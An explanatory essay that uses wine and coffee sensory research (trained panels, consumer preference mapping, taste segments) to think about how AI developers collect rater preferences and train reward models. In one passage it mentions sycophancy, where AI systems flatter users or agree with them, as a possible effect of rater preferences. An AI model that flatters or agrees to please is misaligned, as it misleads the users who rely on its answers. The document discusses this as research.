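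Rinaldi, Vecchio and Moio (2021), in *Differences in Astringency Subqualities Evaluated by Consumers and Trained Assessors*, cite the same study as showing that a group of consumers preferred low-quality wines. Hopfer and Heymann's abstract makes a weaker claim, reporting only that liking did not correlate with medals. Without such a correlation, people will like some wines that won gold and some that won nothing.

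*Consumers Associate High-Quality (Fine) Wines with Complexity, Persistence, and Unpleasant Emotional Responses* (Souza-Coutinho, Brasil and colleagues, 2020) gives more direct evidence that consumers turn down wines that professionals prize. In the study, 104 people in Portugal tasted five white wines, including two aged wines that the researchers classed as "fine", one of them a Burgundy. These two got the lowest overall ratings, although the tasters rated them among the most complex and persistent. The young, fruity wines got the highest overall ratings. The researchers chose the fine wines themselves. The tasters' average age was 26, and older drinkers might have rated the Burgundy higher.

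Still, these consumers noticed the complexity that experts admire but valued it less. That looks like a difference in weighting, and a reference standard for complexity, if anyone could make one, would have taught them to perceive something they already could.

None of these comparisons shows that training caused the experts' tastes. People who already like austere wine may be more likely to become winemakers. *How we learn to like* (Hong, 2025) reviews research on how experience changes liking, including studies that follow the same people over time. Indonesian consumers at first had no clear favorite among versions of a spinach dish made with different Korean soybean pastes, but they had one after four tastings. Hong argues that people who learn to perceive more in a food tend to move toward more complex flavors. The direction can vary, though. In one study, drinkers preferred strong iced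 tea at first and weaker tea after repeated exposure.

In the most relevant experiment in the review, Tempere trained people on reference samples of geosmin, a compound with an earthy smell, and told them to pay attention to earthy odors. Afterward, they rejected wine at a lower level of earthiness than before, while people who got neither the samples nor the instruction didn't change. Because the samples and the instruction came together, either could have caused the shift. Still, the experiment suggests that teaching people to recognize a smell can change how much of it they will tolerate. Hong cautions that it is generally hard to separate what people learn to perceive from what they learn to think about a food.

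This is a good reason for the rule against asking trained panellists what they like. They have spent weeks attending to smells that most drinkers ignore, and Ares and Varela note that they may detect differences too small to matter to consumers. It is tempting to ask anyway, because the panellists are already there with the wine, but Francis and Williamson warn against it.

Even if training didn't change tasters' preferences and 60% of the public preferred wine A, a random panel of ten would lack a majority for A about 37% of the time.

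### When raters should be corrected

But untrained choices aren't always worth preserving. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters as a group tended to prefer long answers, and note that errors can be hard to spot. Raters may prefer a confident, well-written answer with the wrong dose to a hesitant one with the right dose. They may also favor an answer that flatters or agrees with them. Coyne leaves open whether confusion about the raters' role helps explain sycophancy, the tendency of some AI systems to flatter users or agree with them.

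One way to tell whether rater training removes error or imposes a convention is to ask whether raters would change their choice if they learned what the developer knows. Hardly anyone would still prefer an answer after learning that the dose in it is dangerous, so training raters to spot wrong doses removes error. Someone who wants a short answer will probably still want one after learning that the company likes detail, so training raters to prefer detail imposes a convention.

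The test is harder to apply when experience changes what people want. Souza-Coutinho and colleagues describe earlier work in which two or three guided tastings led consumers to like classic European wines more. A wine lover would say that these people had learned to appreciate something good. Likewise, someone who finds a chatbot's detailed answers tiring in the first week may like them after a month. A developer could reasonably give more weight to experienced users' preferences, as long as the experience came from using the chatbot and not from studying the developer's verdicts. Training also doesn't displace a preference if raters had no settled one before it.

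Some labels should follow a standard regardless of what raters prefer. If a developer's safety policy forbids certain instructions for making weapons, the label should record whether an answer breaks the policy, even if the rater thinks the policy is too strict. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in such cases as a problem to fix, because either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap.

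Leaving these cases to general preference could undo the policy. Zhang and colleagues looked at disputed pairs in which one answer complied with a possibly harmful request and the other refused. An AI judge asked to pick the better answer chose the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time, with the rest tied. A developer whose model consistently refused such requests would have scored badly with that judge.

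A written policy also lets outsiders see whose view the labels reflect and object to it. But someone has to choose that view, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the choice may leave out people outside the majority. Even long guidelines leave gaps that raters fill with their own judgement.

### Training on the split itself

For questions where the split is worth keeping, a developer can train a model to predict it. In theory, the Bradley–Terry formula already does this, since a 60–40 split gives a gap of 0.41. But many developers first replace the labels on each pair with the majority vote. If 60% of raters prefer detail, detail wins a five-rater vote 68% of the time, which raises the gap to 0.77 even if the raters have had no training.

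Zhang and colleagues found that training ordinary reward models on every individual label didn't solve the problem. The models still gave disputed pairs about as large a reward gap as pairs on which raters agreed. Apparently, they hadn't learned to recognize which new pairs would divide people.

The researchers' alternative predicts an average score for each answer and also how much people's scores vary around it. Take two pairs in which answer A leads by an average of 0.5 points, and count a gap of more than 1.5 points as a strong preference. The predicted shares for a bell curve are:

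| Standard deviation of the gap | Strongly prefer A | Strongly prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | Almost none |
| 2 | 31% | 16% |

An ordinary reward model could give both pairs the same gap.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by measuring how well models told strongly disputed pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ordinary models they trained scored 0.44 to 0.49. Models that predicted average and spread scored 0.58 and 0.62 on the two datasets, and were just as good as ordinary models at predicting which answer a rater would choose. However, a model that scores about 0.6 still misses a lot of disagreement.

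Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to state the share of people who would prefer one answer. One of their methods needs only a single label per pair. The judge states a probability p that a person will choose the detailed answer, and gets this reward:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the person chose the detailed answer and 0 if not. When 60% of people prefer the detailed answer, a judge that always outputs 0.60 scores 0.76 on average, while one that always outputs 0.95 scores about 0.64. The judge's average score is highest when it outputs the true split, even if each pair is labeled by only one person.

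With the same total number of labels, one label on each of 50,000 questions worked better than ten labels on each of 5,000. A developer may therefore not have to pay a crowd to judge every pair. The predictions were still rough, with a typical error of about 28 percentage points for the better of the two trained models, compared with 29 for a simple rescaling of the untrained model's confidence. Some of that error comes from the targets, which were based on only ten votes each.

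Those votes also came from an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered as a series of randomly chosen personas. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can learn how simulated votes split, but not whether it can do the same for real people. On a separate set of human labels, the trained judge agreed with people 73% of the time, but this measures how often it picked the same winner, not how well it predicted the vote shares.

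A predicted split also doesn't settle what the chatbot should write. The chatbot could give the short answer and offer more, ask what the user wants, or follow the majority. Coyne describes another option, "jury learning" by Gordon and co-authors, which predicts how individual raters would label an item and lets the developer decide which groups count and in what proportion. This makes the choice of whose taste matters explicit, which a majority vote does not.

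All of these methods depend on the labels they learn from. A model trained on careless raters' labels will predict their mistakes as if they were a minority opinion, so blind repeats remain useful. If earlier rater training has led 95% of raters to favor detail, a model that predicts the split perfectly will output 95 to 5.

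## Describing with trained raters and measuring preference with untrained ones

Training raters on shared examples can make their labels more consistent, but it can also replace the tastes the labels are supposed to record. Wine researchers avoid this problem by using two groups. A trained panel describes the wines, and untrained drinkers say how much they like them. Researchers then use a statistical model to find which attributes go with liking, a method called preference mapping.

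### How preference mapping works

The Australian Wine Research Institute's *Wine and consumer needs* covers several years of such studies. A typical one goes like this:

1. The researchers choose 10 to 14 wines that taste very different from one another.
2. A trained panel scores the strength of each attribute. The institute recruits its panellists from the local community and trains them with reference standards.
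3. Regular wine drinkers taste the same wines blind and score how much they like each one on a nine-point scale. They get five to seven wines per session, so they often have to come back the next day.
4. The researchers sort the drinkers into groups with similar likes.
5. For each group, they run a regression, which finds the formula that best predicts the group's liking from the panel's scores.

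The simplest formula is a straight line. Suppose trained raters give three chatbot answers 2, 5 and 8 out of 10 for detail, and two equally large groups of users score how much they like the answers. The regressions give:

group 1's liking = 2 + 0.8 × detail

group 2's liking = 9 − 0.6 × detail

| Detail score | Group 1's liking | Group 2's liking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
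| 5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 6.3 |

Both groups care a lot about detail, but a developer who saw only the averages would think users hardly care about it. Giving everyone the answer with the best average would give group 2 the one it likes least. If each group got its favorite, average liking would rise from 6.3 to 8.1.

If users compared answers instead of scoring them, the developer could still estimate how much each group cares about detail. But the 2 and the 9 at the start of the formulas would cancel, so the developer couldn't tell whether a group liked any of the answers.

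A straight line also has no best amount of detail. As *Subjective (dis)utility of effort*, a study of people's preferences among tasks, points out, someone who fits this model well has a favorite that lies outside the set they were shown. A chatbot trained to maximize group 1's formula would keep adding detail indefinitely. The ideal-point model avoids this by letting liking peak at a middle amount:

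liking = peak − c × (detail − ideal)²

Here c sets how fast liking falls on either side of the ideal. A third group might have an ideal of 5, a peak of 8 and a c of 0.4. Its members would rate the three answers 4.4, 8.0 and 4.4. The best-fitting straight line through those scores is flat at 5.6, so a developer who fitted only straight lines would conclude that this group doesn't care about detail either. Three answers are too few to test the curve, though, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any three points.

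Wine drinkers' liking does show such peaks. The Australian researchers found that people accepted a "cat pee" or sweaty note in Sauvignon Blanc up to a point, then liked the wine less as the note got stronger. One group of red wine drinkers liked a small addition of eucalyptol, which smells of eucalyptus, but not a large one. Even so, *Liking Product Landscape*, which compares mapping methods, cites work in which the curved models are described as seldom used in practice.

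Attribute scores can also help explain why winemakers' quality scores don't track consumers' liking. In one of the institute's studies of red wine, wines with more "hotness" from alcohol tended to get high scores from winemakers and low scores from consumers.

### Six wines and four groups of drinkers

Nguyen, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Sensory and Chemical Drivers of Wine Consumers' Preference*, asked 124 people at a food market in Adelaide to taste six versions of a Shiraz. Five contained an extract of *Ganoderma lucidum*, a medicinal mushroom, in different amounts, added before or after fermentation. The researchers sorted the tasters into four groups by their liking scores, which ran from 1 to 9. Three of the wines are enough to show the pattern:

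| Group | People | No extract | 1 g per litre, added after fermentation | 4 g per litre, added before fermentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 28 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 26 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 26 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Everyone | 124 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

The first two wines both averaged 5.2, although group 2 preferred the plain one by 2.2 points and group 4 preferred the other by 1.6. The wine with the lowest average of the six was group 3's favorite, by a tenth of a point.

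Nguyen and colleagues had 65 untrained people describe the wines by rating the strength of whatever attributes they noticed. The regressions then linked each group's liking to 31 attributes and eight aroma compounds. Group 1, for example, disliked bitterness and the smells of toast and cooked vegetables. When the researchers analysed all the consumers together, nothing strongly predicted disliking.

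These results are fragile because there were 39 possible explanations and only six wines. Many attributes rose and fell together, so the regression can't reliably identify which of them people were responding to. Group 1 seemed to like the wines with floral aromas, yet the regression linked a rose-scented compound to lower liking in that group.

The groups may also look more different than they are. Suppose everyone liked two wines equally and their scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2, which is about the spread in this study. If people were sorted by which wine they scored higher, one group would appear to prefer the first wine by about 2.3 points on average, and the other would appear to prefer the second by as much. The study's method used all six wines and would exaggerate any one gap less, but it has the same weakness. A better test would have people taste the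 wines twice, using the first tasting to form the groups and the second to measure their preferences.

Still, groups with opposite tastes appear often enough that chance is unlikely to explain all of them. The Australian institute found distinct groups in almost all of its studies. In *Chemical and sensory analysis of commercial Navel oranges in California*, 43 children preferred the sweeter fruit and 26 preferred the sour. *Sensory characterisation and consumer preference segmentation* tested Portuguese wines on 84 consumers. Blends of common grape varieties were liked most on average, but some groups liked wines from rare varieties as much or more.

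Guessing who belongs to which group is harder. In the Australian red wine study, years of wine drinking mattered more than age or other demographic differences. According to the Portuguese study, Hopfer and Heymann found no trait, including age, income and wine expertise, that explained their four groups of Cabernet drinkers. An AI developer would probably have to learn users' groups from their choices, too.

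### Coffee tasters get two forms

The coffee trade has officially separated describing a coffee from judging how much one likes it. Professional tasters had long used a 2004 form that produced a single quality score. The Specialty Coffee Association, the largest trade organization in coffee, replaced that form with three standards in 2024, according to Daily Coffee News' *SCA Officially Adopts New Cupping Forms and Standards* (2024). One covers how to prepare and taste the samples.

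The Specialty Coffee Association's *The Coffee Value Assessment (CVA)* separates description from preference. In the descriptive assessment, a taster records the coffee's aroma, flavor, texture and aftertaste in standardized language. In the affective assessment, the taster says how much they like the coffee and which aspects they like or dislike. The association also provides reference examples for smell terms to help tasters agree on what the words mean.

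The new system still differs from preference mapping. The Specialty Coffee Association's *Coffee Value Assessment* (2024) has tasters rate the total intensity of each part of the tasting, such as the fragrance, but not the strength of individual flavors such as "chocolate" or "fruity". A regression on these ratings therefore couldn't show how much chocolate flavor people want. The affective assessment also records an evaluator's impression, based on personal or market preference. A professional's idea of what a market likes may be wrong, as the winemakers' scores suggest, so separating the questions doesn't remove the need for ordinary drinkers.

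### Attribute scores for chatbot answers

Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data come fairly close to an AI version of preference mapping. Annotators first scored each of two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). They then said which answer was better and by how much, from "slightly better" to "much better", and gave their reasons. Three to five people judged most pairs.

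A sensory scientist would object that the same people described the answers and gave preferences, and that they did the describing first. A sensory scientist would also leave a term like helpfulness out of a wine lexicon because, unlike verbosity, it is close to an overall verdict.

The annotators' agreement on preferences depended heavily on which labels Wang and colleagues kept. They measured it with a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

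| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All preference labels | 0.489 |
| The three most similar labels for each pair, leaving out pairs where even those differ by more than two points | 0.843 |
| The same, also leaving out pairs where the labels average out to about zero | 0.878 |

The filtering raised kappa by dropping ratings, although the annotators agreed no more than before. Suppose four annotators give a pair −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favor the first answer. The filter drops the −2 and records a clear preference for the second answer. The −2 may have been a slip, which is the kind of noise Wang and colleagues wanted to remove, but it may also have come from someone with different tastes, whose rating a preference map needs to keep.

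To test whether splitting the judgement helps, the researchers trained one reward model to predict all five scores and another to predict only helpfulness. They compared the two on RewardBench, a public test in which a model picks the better of two answers in 2,985 cases. The five-score model got 92.4 and the helpfulness model 93.0, a difference small enough to be chance, so the extra attributes didn't improve prediction on new items. RewardBench also treats one answer in each pair as correct, so a model that accounts for differences between users scores no higher for it.

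Combining scores and choices worked better. The helpfulness model reached 93.7 after further training on the preference labels, compared with 92.7 for the same training on preferences alone. A model trained to write out the annotators' reasons before naming the winner scored 88.1, lower than the 90.0 for one trained to name only the winner.

A compositional preference model works more like wine research. It scores each answer on several named features, often with the help of an AI model, and then weights those features to fit people's overall choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* took this approach, and its model predicted new people's choices better than an AI judge did. But the judge hadn't learned from the participants' choices, so the model's advantage may have come from that data rather than from scoring features separately. A fair test would train an ordinary reward model on the same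 choices and compare the two on new questions and new people.

### Finding groups among raters

A developer who wants a separate model for each group of raters has to find the groups first. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured how well each pair of annotators agreed on the texts both had labelled, then used a clustering program to group annotators who agreed. For a set of Nigerian Pidgin texts, the program sorted eleven annotators into groups of three, three and five.

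Belay and colleagues tried this on 40 datasets in 18 languages. The tasks were recognizing sentiment, emotion and hate speech, not choosing between chatbot answers. They report that models trained on the groups' labels did better than models trained on majority votes or on each annotator separately.

However, they scored the models on recovering the majority's label, so a model could score well while getting every minority view wrong. They also set the number of groups to the smallest number of labels any text had received, so a dataset with three labels per text would get three groups no matter how many viewpoints its annotators held.

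The method also needs annotators who have labelled the same items, which public preference data often lack. Descriptions let a developer compare what raters want even if they never saw the same pair. Suppose one rater picks the more detailed answer in 16 of 20 pairs that are otherwise well matched, and another does so in 5 of 20 different pairs. If a rater didn't care about detail, the chance of picking the more detailed answer 16 or more times would be only 0.6%, and the chance of picking it 5 or fewer times would be about 2%. The two raters almost certainly want different things. To learn how raters weigh several attributes at once, the developer would need many more choices from each person.

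Users may not need to score anything, either. In *The Hedonext® Method*, an olive oil study, experts rated the oils' attributes and 139 consumers picked an oil. The researchers sorted the consumers into four groups by their picks, and these groups looked much like those based on scores from a nine-point scale. They compared maps of the two groupings only by eye, so the match is only suggestive.

### Where attribute lists fall short

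An attribute's effect on how much drinkers like a wine can depend on what else is in the glass, and a formula that adds up separate attributes leaves this out. The Australian researchers found that many people liked a green, capsicum-like flavor in white wine when it appeared with tropical fruit flavors. In another study, drinkers liked wines low in both sugar and phenolics, the compounds behind astringency and some bitterness, but wines with more phenolics needed more sugar to be liked.

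A researcher can add a term for each combination:

liking = a + b × green + c × tropical + d × green × tropical

If d is positive, green flavor becomes more welcome as the tropical fruit gets stronger. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Five attributes form 10 pairs and 18 form 153, far too many to estimate from a dozen wines. AI developers have an advantage because they can collect choices on thousands of answers.

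The weights can also differ between kinds of product. Brand and colleagues had South African experts tick the smells they noticed in two types of wine and score each wine's quality. High scores were associated with plum and blackcurrant in Pinotage, a red, and with marmalade and orange blossom in Chenin Blanc, a white. Lemon and grapefruit were associated with low scores in Chenin Blanc. Similarly, weights learned from science explanations may be wrong for condolence letters.

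If the list leaves out a quality people care about, the regression may assign its effect to a different one. Suppose users enjoy answers with a joke in them, but nobody scores humor. Jokes tend to come in informal answers, so the regression will show a preference for informality, and a chatbot trained on that result will become chatty without being funny.

Even a long list of attributes may predict an overall verdict poorly. In *Chemosensory Profile of South Tyrolean Pinot Blanc Wines* (Poggesi, Dupas de Matos and colleagues, 2021), panellists with 16 hours of training scored wines on 18 attributes, then judged overall quality, with instructions to base that judgement on the attributes. A regression on the attributes accounted for 59% of the variation in judged quality, but only 26% when tested on observations left out of the fitting.

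These conditions were favorable because the same people supplied both the attribute scores and the verdicts. But we can't conclude that the other 74% came from a holistic sense of quality. The wines came from only two ways of making Pinot Blanc, tasted at different ages, so the regression was fitted to a narrow range of wines. Some of the variation was also random error, which no list of attributes could predict.

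### Estimating what the attributes miss

To find out how much a list of attributes misses, a developer can compare the model's errors with the raters' own inconsistency. If raters score some answers twice without knowing it, the calculation is:

missed part = average squared prediction error − ½ × average squared difference between repeat scores

Halving the squared difference between repeat scores corrects for counting random error twice, once in each score. Suppose the model's squared error on new answers averages 4.0 and the squared difference between repeats averages 5.0. Random error then accounts for 2.5 of the 4.0, and no model could remove it. The remaining 1.5 comes from steady preferences that the model did not predict.

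Preference labels allow a similar calculation. The model states a probability p that a rater will choose answer A, and y is 1 if the rater does and 0 if not:

missed part = average of (p − y)² − ½ × share of repeated pairs on which the rater switched

This works because a rater who chooses A with probability t has a variance of t(1 − t) and switches between two occasions with probability 2t(1 − t), so the variance is half the switching rate. If raters switch on 24% of repeated pairs, random error contributes 0.12 to a model's average squared error. If the model's total is 0.20, the remaining 0.08 is the part it missed, and its predicted probabilities are typically off by the square root of 0.08, or about 28 percentage points.

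Published results usually include only the share of choices a model predicted correctly, which makes the estimate much vaguer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 73.9% of the choices they had felt strongly about. A perfect model could have predicted between about 74% and 85% of these choices, depending on how the difficult pairs are distributed. The actual model predicted 72.8% correctly, so it could be almost perfect or about 12 points short.

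Both formulas assume that the two judgements are independent. Raters who remember their first answer will look too consistent, which makes the missed part look too large. If raters change their minds between sessions, the calculation counts the change as random error and makes the missed part look too small.

A large missed part can have several causes, which a developer can test for separately. If the error keeps falling as the developer adds labels, the model needs more data. Adding curves and combinations of attributes may help if the straight-line formula is wrong, and giving each rater separate weights may help if the groups are too broad. If an ordinary reward model, which reads the whole answer, beats all of these on the same labels, the list of attributes is probably incomplete.

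### A labelling procedure for AI developers

A developer could apply this approach by having trained raters answer the descriptive questions and asking ordinary users which response they prefer overall. Only the descriptive questions should come with anchor examples.

| Question | Who answers | Anchor examples |
|---|---|---|
| How detailed, formal or difficult to read is the answer? | Trained raters | Yes, for several points on each scale |
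| Does it contain factual errors? | Trained raters with the relevant knowledge | Yes, to show how to check a claim and what counts as an error |
| Does it suit the person who asked? | Users, as part of their overall choice | No |
| Which answer is better? | Users | No |

The work would then go as follows:

1. Ask some users to compare answers and explain their choices in their own words. Build the list of attributes from what they mention, and drop words like "helpful" that only express approval. These users shouldn't supply the preference labels, since explaining a choice can change it.
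2. Train the describing raters on the anchor examples and on practice answers with feedback. Before they start, check that they agree with one another, repeat their own scores and can tell different answers apart.
3. Give users pairs of answers to questions like the ones they actually ask. Let them choose freely, without seeing the attributes or any examples, and allow them to say that they have no preference. Show each pair in both orders across users. In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether position or better answers caused the difference.
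4. Repeat about one pair in ten after a few days, with the order swapped. Do the same with some of the describing raters' answers.
5. Fit weights for each group of users, then test them on questions and people that played no part in the fitting. Compare the error with the repeats to see how much the attributes miss.
6. Read the pairs on which the model was confident and wrong but the user chose the same answer twice. These are the best place to look for a missing attribute, because carelessness is unlikely to explain them.

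Both groups also need checks for drift. Every week, the developer can slip answers with agreed scores into the describing raters' work, replacing them often enough that nobody memorizes them. To check for drift among users, the developer can show the same set of pairs to new people every few months.

Experience with a product can change what users want. In the Australian institute's studies, repeated exposure to wines changed most people's liking only slightly but had a larger effect on newcomers, who moved toward richer reds. A wine course raised people's scores for the wines overall but left their preferences mostly the same. A developer might therefore track new and experienced users separately.

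The new answers should include some that are long and repetitive and some that are short and full of facts, to catch describing raters who agree only because they share a mistake. Raters who give the repetitive answers high marks for detail are scoring length and need more training, even if they agree with each other.

If the attributes still predict users' choices poorly, the developer can train an ordinary reward model on the same choices, because users made them without having to fill in a rubric first.
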